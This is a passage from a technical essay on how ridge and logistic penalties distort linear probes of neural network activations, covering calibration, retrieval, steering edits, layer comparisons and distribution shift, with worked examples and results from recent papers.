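| Hindi to English | 2.9% | 14.4% | 31.1% | 23.75 | 10.45 |
| Animal photographs | 22.6% | 34.5% | 41.3% | 2.61 | 0.08 |

Reversal gave the highest accuracy and the lowest skewness in every row. The skewness of 2.61 for photographs is close to 2.67, the maximum for ten labels, which occurs when one label has a higher count than the other nine and those nine are equal.

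They chose λ by cross-validation and did not report how accuracy changed with it, so the results don't separate the effect of the penalty from that of information loss. For the synthetic task, we can estimate both. Each projection keeps a tenth of the original dimensions, so the population R² is about 0.10. OLS predictions for new examples would be about 37% as long as the targets, and the λ with the lowest squared error would reduce this to 27%. Most of the shortening therefore comes from information loss.

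### Rescaling and cosine similarity

Two simpler remedies keep the usual direction. One is to lengthen the predictions. The other is to compare them with the candidates by cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. Shigeto and colleagues left cosine similarity for future work. The table gives rough estimates for their synthetic task, calculated from a normal approximation with the 2,000 test vectors as candidates.

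| Method | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ridge with the lowest squared error | 5% |
| OLS | 12% |
| OLS, predictions rescaled to the targets' spread | 70% |
| OLS, predictions divided by the response slope | 85% |
| OLS, cosine similarity | 85% |
| Reversed OLS | 85% |

The estimates for OLS and reversed OLS are close to the published 13.8% and 87.6%. The penalty that minimises squared error more than halves the accuracy, although it shortens the predictions less than information loss does. Multiplying the OLS predictions by their calibration slope, about 0.74, would shorten them further and lower the accuracy to the 5% in the top row.

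Cosine similarity does about as well as reversal here because the vectors' lengths carry little information about which candidate is right. Doubling the prediction would solve the example at the start, but cosine similarity would not, because the candidates at (3, 0) and (0.8, 0) lie in the same direction and get the same score.

Rescaling and cosine similarity both fail when the shrinkage is unequal, as in the simulation. Suppose a word vector's first coordinate depends on a feature component with k = 0.91 and its second on one with k = 0.09. The map then turns (1, 3) into (0.91, 0.27), which points in almost the same direction as the vector for a wrong word at (3, 1). Reversing the regression avoids this error because the shrinkage then depends on the variances of the word vectors' components instead of the features'. But it creates the same problem for words that differ mainly along low-variance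 components of the word space.

### What reversal costs

Reversal can favour candidates that are too long. In the original example, suppose that the image features equal the right word's vector and the reversed map halves every word. The query stays at (3, 0), the right word moves to (1.5, 0) and the wrong word moves from (0.8, 0) to (0.4, 0), so the right word is now closest to the query. But another wrong word at (5, 0) would move to (2.5, 0), which is closer still. Such errors are less likely in hundreds of dimensions, where few candidates point in nearly the same direction.

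Reversing the regression also means that R² measures how well the target predicts the activations, rather than the reverse. The activations may contain a great deal that is unrelated to the target, so R² can be low even when they determine the target completely. The method can choose from a list of candidates, but it doesn't produce an estimate of the target vector that we could check for compression.

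Shrinkage also causes problems when the shrunken vectors compete with vectors that ridge did not produce. In *CAST*, Heyden, Ullah and colleagues (2026) add new classes to a trained image classifier by using ridge to map text descriptions of classes to the classifier's weight vectors. They set λ to 1, which equals the average non-zero eigenvalue of their (uncentred) text vectors, so a direction of average strength keeps half of its weight. They found that using the new weight vectors alongside the trained ones biases the classifier toward the old classes, which they attribute to the difference in scale.

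Their solution is to calculate probabilities separately for old and new classes and choose the group whose top class has the higher probability. Scale still affects the choice, because shrinking the scores lowers the top probability. With two classes, scores of 4 and 0 give the top class a probability of 98%, but scores of 2 and 0 give it only 88%. A separate temperature for each group could compensate. On a later version of the animal dataset, accuracy on new classes was 60 to 80% for most combinations of models when only new classes were candidates, but 46.2% in the test where old classes were also candidates.

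### Maps between language models

In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) fitted ridge maps between the residual streams of 11 language models, so that a direction found in one model could serve as a probe in another. They derived the error that the penalty's bias causes in a direction carried between models, and defined a coverage score as the direction's length after shrinkage divided by its length before.

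One of their directions ranks the possible answers to a question by how likely they are to be correct. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, a map fitted to ordinary questions had a coverage of 0.58, and the carried direction gave 16% of the accuracy gain that the receiving model's own direction gave. When they added unlabelled questions, paired with candidate answers, to the map's training data, coverage rose to 0.83 and the carried direction's share of the gain rose to 88%. A carried sentiment probe improved from 81.7% to 89.6% accuracy, about the same as the receiving model's own probe.

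More varied training data remedies this by weakening the shrinkage along the neglected directions. But a low coverage score does not always mean that the direction is wrong. If k were 0.5 everywhere, the score would be 0.5, but the carried direction would be exactly right.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) chooses λ by the cosine similarity between mapped and true vectors on held-out data. As λ grows, the mapped vectors shrink toward zero while their direction approaches a limit. Cosine similarity doesn't penalise this shrinkage, and in one comparison cross-validation chose a λ large enough to be near this limit. That is reasonable when only direction matters, but the same map could fail badly when vectors are compared by Euclidean distance. *Cross-Version Compatibility of TESSERA Embeddings Through Lightweight Translation* (2026) reports squared error, cosine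 similarity and retrieval accuracy together, which makes a conflict between measures easier to notice.

### Maps from brain recordings

In *Retrieval-Based Brain Decoding by Alignment, not Complexity*, Ciferri, Ferrante and Toschi (2026) mapped brain scans of people looking at photographs to image embeddings. Ridge regression had a lower squared error (0.188 against 0.262) than a linear map trained to pick out the right image, but retrieved the right image less often (15.8% against 24.3%). They attribute the difference to the training objective.

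Uniform shrinkage of centred vectors can't explain this 8.5-point gap, because the evaluation used cosine similarity, but unequal shrinkage could contribute, as could the amount of training data. The linear map that scored 24.3% was trained on data from several people, and its accuracy fell to 18.8% when it was trained on one person at a time. If ridge was also fitted to each person separately, the training objective accounts for only about 3 of the 8.5 percentage points.

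Other brain studies avoid or correct the loss of scale without treating it as regularisation bias. In *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity*, Banville, Benchetrit and colleagues (2025) score their ridge baseline by the correlation between predicted and true values of each feature, which uniform shrinkage does not affect. *Reconstructing Natural Scenes from fMRI Patterns using BigBiGAN* (2020) rescales its predicted vectors to the mean and standard deviation of the training vectors, because its image generator is sensitive to their distribution.

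Work on retrieving images from EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp, tries to correct for hubs, the candidates that are close to many queries. A common correction, cross-domain similarity local scaling, lowers their scores. According to *SATTC* (2026), it can penalise rare classes too heavily and leave some dense hubs in place. *GALA* (Forest, Lioi and colleagues, 2026) combines it with two other adjustments that use a new person's unlabelled recordings. Accuracy among 200 images rose from 28% to 67% over 53 minutes of use. *GALA* corrects for hubs even though its predictions come from a trained neural encoder rather than ridge regression, so a hub in a probe's answers is not by itself evidence of a ridge penalty.

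## Classification probes: probabilities, thresholds and layer comparisons

Many probes predict a class, such as whether a statement is true or false, instead of a number. The usual model is logistic regression, which computes log-odds g = b + w·x and converts them into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). Log-odds of 0 give a probability of 0.5, and log-odds of 3 give 0.95. A penalty on the weights pulls these probabilities toward the base rate, the share of positive examples in the training data.

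### How the penalty compresses probabilities

Penalised logistic regression minimises

−Σᵢ log(probability of example i's correct class) + (λ/2) Σⱼ wⱼ²

If yᵢ is 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones, setting the derivatives to zero gives

Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) = 0 and λw = Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢ

The equation on the left comes from the unpenalised intercept, so the average predicted probability on the training data equals the base rate at every λ. As λ grows, the weights go to zero and each prediction approaches the base rate.

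Suppose the classes are balanced and the penalty halves all the log-odds. An example with log-odds of 3 drops to 1.5, and its probability falls from 0.95 to 0.82. Decisions at a threshold of 0.5 stay the same, because halving doesn't change the sign of the log-odds. But an alarm set at 0.9 no longer fires for this example. It fires only for examples whose probability would be at least 0.988 without the penalty.

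When one class is rare, the penalty can change decisions even at a threshold of 0.5. A base rate of 1% corresponds to log-odds of −4.6. If an example would have log-odds of 3 without the penalty, and the penalty halves the distance from the base rate, its log-odds become −0.8. Its probability of belonging to the rare class falls from 0.95 to 0.31, so the probe no longer assigns it to that class.

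In ridge regression, k is the same for weak and strong effects, but in logistic regression it depends on the strength of the effect. Suppose a single input is 1 for half of the examples and −1 for the other half, and λ/n is 0.09. The penalty then reduces true log-odds of ±3 to ±1.5, but ±0.5 only to ±0.36, which is 73% of the original. The log loss is flatter where probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so shrinking the log-odds there increases the loss less.

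### When a linear model separates the classes perfectly

If some direction separates the training classes without error, multiplying its weights by a larger number always lowers the log loss. The unpenalised weights therefore grow without limit, and λ alone determines where they stop. In the example with one input, suppose that every positive example has the value 1 and every negative one −1:

| λ/n | Log-odds of a positive example | Probability |
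|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.84 |
| 0.001 | 5.2 | 0.995 |
| 0.00001 | 9.3 | 0.9999 |

The data are the same in all three rows, so the difference between 84% and 99.99% confidence says nothing about the network.

Training data for probes is often linearly separable. Gao and colleagues found separable data in 152 of 168 dataset-layer combinations (six datasets, 28 layers). Separability is weak evidence that a layer encodes a concept, because a linear model can usually separate even random labels when there are fewer than twice as many examples as dimensions.

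### Measures that ignore scale and measures that don't

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, give a formula for two normally distributed classes with the same covariance matrix Σ and a difference Δ between their means:

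AUC = Φ(w·Δ/√(2wᵀΣw))

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling w doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the AUC depends on the direction of the weights and not on their length. Its maximum is Φ(s/√2), where s is the distance between the class means along the best direction, in within-class standard deviations.

The table applies this to balanced classes with s = 2 and two uncorrelated components that contribute equally to the separation. In the last column, the penalty leaves 91% of the weight on one component and 9% on the other, as in the two-component regression example.

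| Measure | Ideal weights | All weights halved | Unequal shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 84% | 84% | 78% |
| Positive examples above 0.9 | 46% | 12% | 18% |
| Log loss | 0.356 | 0.407 | 0.465 |
| Log loss after the best rescaling | 0.356 | 0.356 | 0.461 |

Halving the weights doesn't change the AUC or the accuracy, but an alarm set to go off at a probability of 0.9 now misses most of the positive examples it used to catch. A researcher can correct this by fitting a second logistic regression with the held-out log-odds as its only input, then multiplying the log-odds by that regression's slope. This slope is the classifier's version of the calibration slope, and here it is 2. Unequal shrinkage changes the direction of the weights, which makes every measure worse, and rescaling corrects almost none of the loss.

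We can work out where the rotation leads as λ grows. When the weights are small, every pᵢ is close to the base rate π, and the equation for the weights becomes

λw ≈ nπ(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean activations of the two classes. A strongly penalised probe therefore points along the difference between the class means. That is the best direction only if the activations vary equally in all directions within each class. At the other extreme, as λ approaches zero on separable data, the direction approaches the one with the widest margin between the classes.

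The AUC can also hide large differences between layers. Hai and Li measured separations s of roughly 8 to 40 on sentence pairs that differ only in a demographic marker, such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", but the AUC was about 1.0 throughout. If only 30% of the sentences contain a marker, their formula gives a maximum AUC of 0.754 for s = 8 and 0.755 for s = 40. A low AUC on such data comes from the sentences without markers, so it does not indicate a poorly chosen penalty.

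Rounding can make even the AUC depend on the scale of the log-odds. In 32-bit arithmetic, a probability rounds to exactly 1 once the log-odds exceed about 17, so an almost unpenalised probe may give many examples the same score. Johny and Sankoorikal (2026), in *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, report a scoring difference caused by this rounding. Computing the AUC from the log-odds avoids the problem.

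### Choosing λ for each model, layer and concept

RAPTOR, the method of Gao and colleagues, is a logistic probe with a separately tuned λ for each combination of model, layer and concept. After standardising the activations, it tries 100 penalties, from the strongest (λ = 10,000 in the notation used here) to the weakest (λ = 0.01). It keeps the penalty with the highest validation accuracy, or the strongest of these if several tie.

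When classes are balanced, accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 barely depends on the scale of the weights, so this procedure selects a good direction but not good probabilities. On an easy concept, many penalties may reach the same accuracy, and the procedure then selects the one that compresses the probabilities most. Anyone who needs the probabilities should choose λ by log loss or recalibrate afterwards.

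The table compares RAPTOR with four alternatives. One uses a fixed penalty of λ = 1. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) uses the difference between the class means, Gaussian concept subspaces (GCS) represent a concept as a distribution over directions, and xRFM is a nonlinear method. Accuracy is the average over six models and six datasets. Stability is the average absolute cosine similarity between the directions from 20 refits, each leaving out a random fifth of the training data. The table gives the median stability over 18 combinations of model and dataset.

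| Method | Accuracy, all layers | Accuracy, best layer | Stability, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPTOR | 81.9% | 86.6% | 0.90 |
| Fixed penalty | 78.3% | 83.6% | 0.81 |
| CAA | 74.7% | 82.7% | 0.99 |
| GCS | 78.5% | 84.9% | 0.95 |
| xRFM | 81.9% | 86.4% | 0.70 |

CAA is the most stable method and the least accurate. This is what we would expect from the direction that a very strong penalty produces. Estimates of class means change little when a few examples drop out, but the difference between them ignores how the activations vary within each class. Stability is therefore no guarantee that a direction is right. (The figure for xRFM is not strictly comparable, because its directions are in standardised coordinates.)

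Tuning the penalty helped most on the difficult datasets. Averaged over models and layers, the gain was 6.0 percentage points on a set of general claims and 5.4 on hate speech, but only 0.8 on statements about cities, where probes with the fixed penalty already reached 91.5%.

The data split also affects accuracy. On CounterFact, a dataset of true and false factual statements, RAPTOR's accuracy over all layers was 75.4% with random splits and 79.4% when all statements about the same subject went into the same part of the data. GCS's accuracy changed by less than one point. If the same subject occurs in both a true and a false statement, a random split can put one in the training set and the other in the test set. A probe that memorises the subject's label in training then gets the test statement wrong. If the validation data has the same flaw, choosing λ on it tunes λ partly to reduce these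 errors.

### What the theory says about accuracy and stability

Gao and colleagues also analyse penalised logistic regression mathematically, in a model where the activations are independent and normally distributed and the true log-odds are linear in them. The learned weight vector has a component of length A along the true direction and a component of length B perpendicular to it. As the number of examples n and the number of dimensions p grow at a fixed ratio, both lengths converge to fixed values that depend on λ, n/p and the strength of the signal.

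Accuracy depends on the weights only through A/B. The cosine similarity between probes fitted to separate samples is approximately

A²/(A² + B²)

This also depends only on A/B, so one ratio determines both accuracy and stability. A penalty that shrinks A and B by the same factor changes the probabilities but not the accuracy or stability. When A/B = 3, the similarity is 0.9, and the learned and true directions classify 10% of examples differently. When A/B = 1, the similarity is 0.5 and they disagree on 25%.

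Any two of the refitted probes shared about 80% of their training examples, so the measured stability of 0.90 does not imply A/B = 3. If the noise in the weights averages out over examples as it does in a mean, two such probes also share about 80% of their noise. A similarity of 0.90 would then correspond to only about 0.5 for probes fitted to separate samples. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that a published direction could be quite different if another group fitted the probe to its own data.

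To test the theory on real activations, Gao and colleagues varied n for 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer, and compared the measured accuracy with a prediction based on the theory. The median rank correlation between the two was 0.86. They conclude that accuracy depends mainly on n/p, but p stayed constant within each comparison, so the experiment can't separate the effect of n/p from that of n alone. Each correlation was also the best over all the penalties they tried, so the agreement looks closer than it would with a penalty chosen in advance.

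### Steering to a target probability

Some researchers use a probe's probability to decide how strongly to edit a network's activations. Gao and colleagues add a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations, and choose the smallest multiple that brings the probability to 0.9999, or log-odds of 9.21. For an activation with log-odds g, the required length of the edit is

(9.21 − g)/‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector in the original coordinates. If the penalty halves w and the activation starts at log-odds of 0, the edit must be twice as long. The target is the same, but the network receives a much larger push.

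In their experiments, the median edit length ranged from 3.6 to 12.4 across tasks, but the longest edit was 249. The longest edits were mostly in late layers. Late activations may be larger, and the separately tuned penalties may have compressed the log-odds more in some layers than in others, so the long edits don't show that concepts are harder to change in late layers.

The edits always reached the target probability. This follows from the formula, because the same probe sets the target and measures the result. In a separate test, a language model rated the sentiment of generated film reviews from 1 to 10. The average rating for the target sentiment was 1.74 without steering, 2.14 with GCS and 2.88 with RAPTOR, so edits that reached a probe probability of 0.9999 changed the text only modestly. Edits of equal length would make the comparison between methods more informative, since a probe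 with smaller weights needs a longer edit to reach the same probability.

### Comparing models and layers

A fixed penalty can reverse a comparison between models. The table shows the accuracy, averaged over layers, of hate speech probes in three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba. The standard deviation across five random splits was at most 0.6 points.

| Model | Dimensions | Fixed penalty | Tuned penalty |
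|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 68.7% | 70.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 67.7% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5,120 | 66.3% | 74.0% |

Larger models appear to represent hate speech less well when the penalty is fixed at λ = 1, but better when it is tuned. The fixed penalty is probably too weak, so the probes overfit more as the number of dimensions grows. The same problem may have hidden an advantage of Llama-2-13B in reading numbers, though for hate speech the larger models' advantage is visible with a tuned probe.

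Layers within one model have the same number of dimensions, but their activations can differ in scale, which changes the effect of a fixed λ. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) trained logistic probes with λ = 1 at every layer of TabPFNv2, a transformer that receives a table in which some rows have class labels and predicts the labels of the others. The probes' accuracy, averaged over 49 datasets, rose from 0.47 at layer 8 to 0.78 at layer 9.

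The penalty's suppression of the signal at layer 8 probably does not explain this jump by itself. A probe with an intercept and a very strong penalty predicts the most common class for every row, which would be right about half the time on these datasets. An accuracy of 0.47 is slightly worse than that, so something other than shrinkage must have lowered it.

Sweeping λ directly tests whether the scale of the activations matters, because changing λ by a factor of 10,000 has the same effect as changing the scale by a factor of 100. If accuracy at both layers hardly changes across such a sweep, no difference in scale within that range can explain the jump.

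But a sweep would not reveal every problem with the comparison. Biloš and colleagues describe fitting the probe to the labelled rows and testing it on the unlabelled ones. The network receives the labels as input, so in early layers the probe may learn to read the supplied label, which the test rows lack. It would then fail on the test rows at any λ. An experiment without a probe gives better evidence that layer 9 matters. When the researchers replaced this layer's attention pattern with a uniform one, the model's own accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49.

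Ridge regression can serve as a classifier, with one target per class that is 1 for members and 0 for other examples. In *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026) use such probes to select the most useful layers of a network, and argue that the penalty makes scores comparable across layers and models. The penalty does make the scores more stable, but a shared λ still favours layers with large activations. Another term in their selection score also favours these layers, because it increases with the area of triangles between class means, which grows a hundredfold when the activations grow tenfold.

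### When a probe is trained too briefly

The comparison by Johny and Sankoorikal shows how much the fitting of a probe can contribute to an apparent improvement in a network. They re-examined a result by Dani and Liebe, who had reported that extra training on unlabelled EEG recordings raised the AUC for detecting seizures by 36.2 points for one network, BIOT, and 29.5 for another, CBraMod. (One point is 0.01.)

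Two choices in the released code, both unrelated to a penalty, had a large effect. By default, the code applied the extra training to a randomly initialised network but compared the result with a pretrained one. It also read CBraMod's activations after a layer meant for reconstructing the input, with dropout (the random zeroing of activations) switched on. After both choices were corrected, the gains on the original data split were −0.6 and +0.01 points.

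On other data splits, some gains remained as long as the probes used one fixed training recipe of 10 epochs, including two gains close to 21 points. Johny and Sankoorikal then gave every probe the same search over 30 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, with up to 500 epochs and early stopping on validation data. The two large gains shrank, and the average gains across 18 comparisons ranged from −1.1 to +5.7 points. Twelve of these were statistically equivalent to zero within a margin of 3 points, and the other six were inconclusive.

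Uniform shrinkage can't explain the difference between the two recipes, because it doesn't affect the AUC. But a probe learns weak components more slowly than strong ones, so short training also rotates its direction. If the extra training of the network strengthened the components that carry the signal, a briefly trained probe would improve even without new information in the activations. A longer-trained probe would gain less, as happened here.

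### When the best penalty is at the edge of the grid

When a search selects the weakest or strongest penalty in its grid, a better value may lie outside the grid. Selecting the weakest penalty may mean that validation performance was still improving as λ fell, and that the chosen probe is still over-shrunk. Selecting the strongest may mean that the probe detected little signal and performed best with predictions close to the base rate.

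An edge value doesn't prove that the fit is bad, however. If performance is nearly flat over the last few values, extending the grid will change the score very little, even if it changes the probabilities a lot. Ties can also produce edge values. Under RAPTOR's rule, a concept that the probe classifies perfectly at every penalty always gets the strongest penalty.

Much of a weight-decay grid may have no real effect on the probe. AdamW, the optimiser in Johny and Sankoorikal's fixed recipe, shrinks the weights at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. At their learning rate of 0.0004, a weight decay of 0.01 removes only 0.4% of a weight over 1,000 steps, and a weight decay of 1 removes 33%. After such a short run, all values below 0.01 give almost the same probe, so which of them is selected depends on chance, and the smallest is selected at least as often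 as its neighbours.

The simplest check is to extend the grid by a factor of 100 beyond the edge and refit. If the AUC and the log loss both stay the same, the old grid was wide enough. If only the log loss improves, the old grid mainly distorted the scale of the probabilities, and recalibration may be enough. If the AUC improves as well, the direction of the weights has changed, and any comparison of layers that relied on the old grid needs repeating.

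## A transformer tested on data unlike its training data

A probe may score lower on a new kind of data because the network represents the target less well there, because the probe suits the new data badly, or because the new data contains less information about the target. We usually can't separate these causes because we don't know how well anyone could predict the target from the data. Garg trained small transformers on a task for which he could calculate the best possible prediction, then tested them on data from a different distribution.

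The task is meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies of the same effect. Each example contains 32 studies. The estimate xᵢ from study i scatters around the overall effect μ for two reasons. One is sampling error, whose variance σᵢ² the transformer receives. The other is that the true effect differs between studies, with a variance τ² that the transformer never sees. The estimates therefore follow

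xᵢ ~ N(μ, σᵢ² + τ²)

The transformer learns to predict μ from the estimates and their sampling variances. A good prediction gives each study a weight of 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), its precision, so the transformer has to infer τ² from how widely the estimates scatter. Garg probed the activations for τ² and for the logarithm of the total precision:

T = log Σᵢ 1/(σᵢ² + τ²)

In the training data, τ² ranged from 0 to 0.5, and sampling error typically made up 31% of a study's total variance. The shifted data had smaller, noisier studies and τ² values up to 1.5, and sampling error's typical share rose to 71%.

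For the largest of five models, with 794,000 parameters, the probe's R² fell on unfamiliar data from 0.64 to 0.40 for log total precision and from 0.64 to 0.34 for τ². The model's squared error in predicting μ rose twelvefold. Judging by these numbers alone, the representation seems to have broken down.

(Garg's probes were not always linear. For each target he tried ridge regression, a small neural network and two models built from decision trees, and kept whichever did best on separate data. Ridge alone reached 0.60 and 0.40 for log total precision.)

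### Floor, ceiling and recovered share

Garg compares each score with two reference points. The floor is the highest R² that anyone could reach from a declared set of simple inputs, in this case the sampling variances alone. The ceiling is the highest R² that anyone could reach from the full input. For either set of inputs, the value is

1 − (average variance of T given the inputs)/(variance of T)

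Because Garg generated the data himself, he could calculate both points by numerical integration. For the ceiling, Bayes' rule gives the probability of every possible τ² in light of the 32 results, and averaging T over these probabilities gives the best prediction. The recovered share is then

(probe R² − floor)/(ceiling − floor)

For log total precision, this is (0.64 − 0.012)/(0.822 − 0.012) = 0.78 on the training distribution and (0.40 − 0.092)/(0.466 − 0.092) = 0.82 on the shifted one.

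| Target | Data | Floor | Ceiling | Probe R² | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log total precision | Training distribution | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Log total precision | Shifted | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| τ² | Training distribution | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| τ² | Shifted | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.85 |

For log total precision, the recovered share varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.08, so the rise from 0.78 to 0.82 is not evidence of improvement. But the share clearly did not fall sharply. The shifted data contained less information about the target, and the activations kept roughly the same share of it.

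The gap between floor and ceiling can narrow because the floor rises or because the ceiling falls. If sampling error dominates completely, the total precision hardly depends on τ², so the sampling variances are enough to predict it. The floor then rises toward the ceiling, and a probe could score well even if the transformer had not inferred anything about τ². Here the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09. Most of the narrowing came from a fall in the ceiling, because the scatter of noisier estimates is weaker evidence about τ².

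### Why conditional probing suggested the opposite

Conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures how much a representation adds to a baseline. For a numerical target, the researcher fits one probe to the baseline inputs and another to both those inputs and the activations, then subtracts the first R² from the second. Garg used the sampling variances as the baseline and ridge regression for every fit. The gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31 for log total precision and from 0.64 to 0.34 for τ², as if the representation had lost almost half of its useful content.

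With ideal predictors, the gain can't exceed the distance between floor and ceiling. That distance, which Garg again estimated with ridge, fell from 0.62 to 0.33 for log total precision. When the available information halves, the gain halves too, even if the network still represents the same fraction of it. Dividing the gain by the distance gives 0.95 on both kinds of data.

Conditional probing corrects a different problem. If a representation discards some of the simple inputs while adding something new, a probe on the activations alone will understate what it adds. The correction made almost no difference in this experiment, where adding the sampling variances to the activations changed the ridge probe's R² by at most 0.01.

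### Evidence that the probes were refitted

Garg never states outright that he refitted the activation probes on the shifted data, but his results strongly suggest it. The sampling variances contain no information about τ², so a model that uses only them can do no better than predict the mean of its training targets. If Garg had kept the models from the original data, they would have predicted about 0.25 for every shifted example, where the true mean is 0.75. With a variance of 0.1875 for the shifted τ², this would give an R² of

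−0.5²/0.1875 = −1.33

He reports a floor of 0.00, so he must have refitted at least the models for the floor.

The scores for the activations support the same conclusion. A probe whose predictions stayed within the original range of 0 to 0.5 could reach an R² of at most −0.19 on the shifted τ², but the reported value is 0.34. A linear probe can predict values outside its training range, but to reach 0.34 it would have had to extrapolate well to three times the largest value it was trained on.

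A refitted probe shows that the information is still in the activations, but not that weights learned on the original data can still extract it. The transformer's own output layer has only such weights, which may help explain why its predictions of μ got worse even though the recovered share held up. On the training distribution, the transformer's error was 1.03 times that of an ideal estimator that knows τ². On the shifted data, it was 2.08 times. The ideal estimator's own error rose about sixfold, which accounts for much of the transformer's twelvefold increase. Garg did not calculate how well μ can be predicted without knowing τ², so we don't know how much of the remaining doubling the transformer could have avoided.

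### When the mean moves and the probe stays the same

A researcher who fits a ridge probe once and applies it to new data faces an additional error. Suppose the activations determine the target exactly, and the mean target in the new data is higher than the training mean by Δ. If this difference lies along a component with shrinkage factor k, the predictions rise by only kΔ. Every prediction therefore lags by

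(1 − k)Δ

in addition to whatever error the penalty would have caused without the shift.

If birth years in the training data have a mean of 1800 and a standard deviation of 100, and k = 0.8, then predictions for a test set with the same spread but a mean of 1500 are 60 years too late on average, and R² drops from 0.96 to 0.60. The correlation is still exactly 1 and the calibration slope is still 1.25, because adding a constant to all predictions affects neither. A researcher could estimate this offset from the average error on 25 labelled people from the new data, with a standard error of 4 years, and then correct the intercept without refitting the weights.

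The lag depends on which component moved. In the earlier two-component example, the factors were 0.91 and 0.09. If the mean birth year rises by 100 years, the predictions lag by 9 years when the rise comes through the strong component and by 91 years when it comes through the weak one. The probe's R² on its original data can't be used to predict this difference, since it doesn't depend on how future data will shift.

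If the researcher builds the new test set by selecting people by birth year, information loss adds to the lag. As in the simulation, the average prediction then moves by only k·r² times the shift Δ in the target, so the total lag is (1 − k·r²)Δ. Refitting the probe on the original data with a smaller λ would reduce only the part of the lag caused by the penalty.

### Ridge theory under distribution shift

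Theoretical work usually combines this lag with the rest of the squared bias. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, centre the activations on the training mean and measure their spread in the new data around that same point. For a single component with true weight a, the squared bias is then

(1 − k)²a²(variance in the new data + squared shift of the mean)

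For the birth years with a mean of 1500, this gives 0.04 × (100² + 300²) = 4,000 squared years, of which 3,600 come from the shift of the mean.

Tang and colleagues study activations with a few strong components and many weak ones. They prove that as training data increase, the error of ridge regression can fall as fast under a distribution shift as without one, provided that the new data remain small along the weak components. If the new data vary strongly along those components, ridge can do much worse. In one of their examples, its excess error falls no faster than 1/√n at any λ, whereas the excess error of truncation, which drops the weak components, falls as 1/n.

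This result favours truncation only because the weak components in the example carry no signal. The ridge weights on those components are noise, which the new data magnify, and a penalty strong enough to suppress the noise also shrinks the signal in the strong components. Truncation has k = 0 along the weak components, so its predictions don't change when the data shift along them, even if those components carry part of the target.

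So far the relationship between activations and target has stayed the same. *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift* (Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2025) analyses ridge when that relationship changes. If the true weight on a component changes from a to ã, the bias depends on ka − ã instead of (k − 1)a. Shrinkage then helps if the new weight is smaller. For example, if ã = 0.8a, shrinking by a factor of k = 0.8 gives zero bias, while OLS overestimates the weight.

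More training data can increase the test error. With no data, ridge predicts the mean and its error is proportional to ã². With unlimited data, it learns the old weight and its error is proportional to (a − ã)². The second error is larger whenever the new weight is less than half the old one. Nguyen and colleagues show that, for components of equal variance and a penalty tuned to the original data, the error moves steadily from the first value to the second as training data are added.

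If the new weight is larger than the old one, the best factor can exceed 1, which requires a negative λ. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (*Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, 2024) prove that the best penalty can be negative when the relationship between inputs and targets changes, and also when only the distribution of the inputs changes. Negative penalties are therefore better justified here than in the simulated probe, where the data did not shift.

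Cross-validation on the original data can't find the best λ for shifted data. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) treats a penalty tuned on the original distribution and one tuned on the shifted distribution as separate cases. For one component, a change in the spread of the activations multiplies squared bias and variance by the same factor, so the best k doesn't change. But a ridge probe applies one λ to many components. If a weak component matters more in the new data, a λ that was a good compromise before may now be much too strong.

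The activations of Garg's transformers may relate to τ² differently on the shifted data. τ² never exceeded 0.5 in training, so the activations may compress larger values. Refitting the probe can at least partly compensate for this. Applying the original probe to the shifted data, and then correcting only its intercept, would help show how much of the original relationship remains.

### Whether shared regularisation cancels the bias

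Researchers can rarely calculate exact reference points and have to estimate them by fitting models to the simple inputs and to the full input. If they use the same regularised models for these fits as for the probe, the bias might cancel. For a uniform factor k and exact weights, the measured R² is

k(2 − k)r²

If k is the same for the floor, the ceiling and the probe, the multiplier k(2 − k) appears in every term of the recovered share and cancels. With k = 0.5, all three scores fall by a quarter, but the share doesn't change.

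But using the same procedure doesn't guarantee the same k. Garg's ridge models standardise their inputs and choose among 21 penalties by cross-validation. For the meta-analysis task, the floor used 43 features, the ceiling used 114, and the probe of the largest model used 128 activations. These sets of inputs can differ greatly in how they vary and in how the target depends on them. If k were 0.5 for the ceiling alone, the ceiling's estimate would drop from 0.82 to 0.62, and a probe R² of 0.64 would yield a recovered share of 1.04. A share above 1 is clearly an error, but the same problem could raise a share from 0.7 to 0.9 without looking unusual.

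Garg's ridge-only results show how large the inflation can be. The table compares the reported shares with those calculated from the exact reference points, for log total precision.

| Data | Ridge probe R² | Ridge ceiling | Share with ridge reference points | Exact ceiling | Share with exact reference points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training distribution | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
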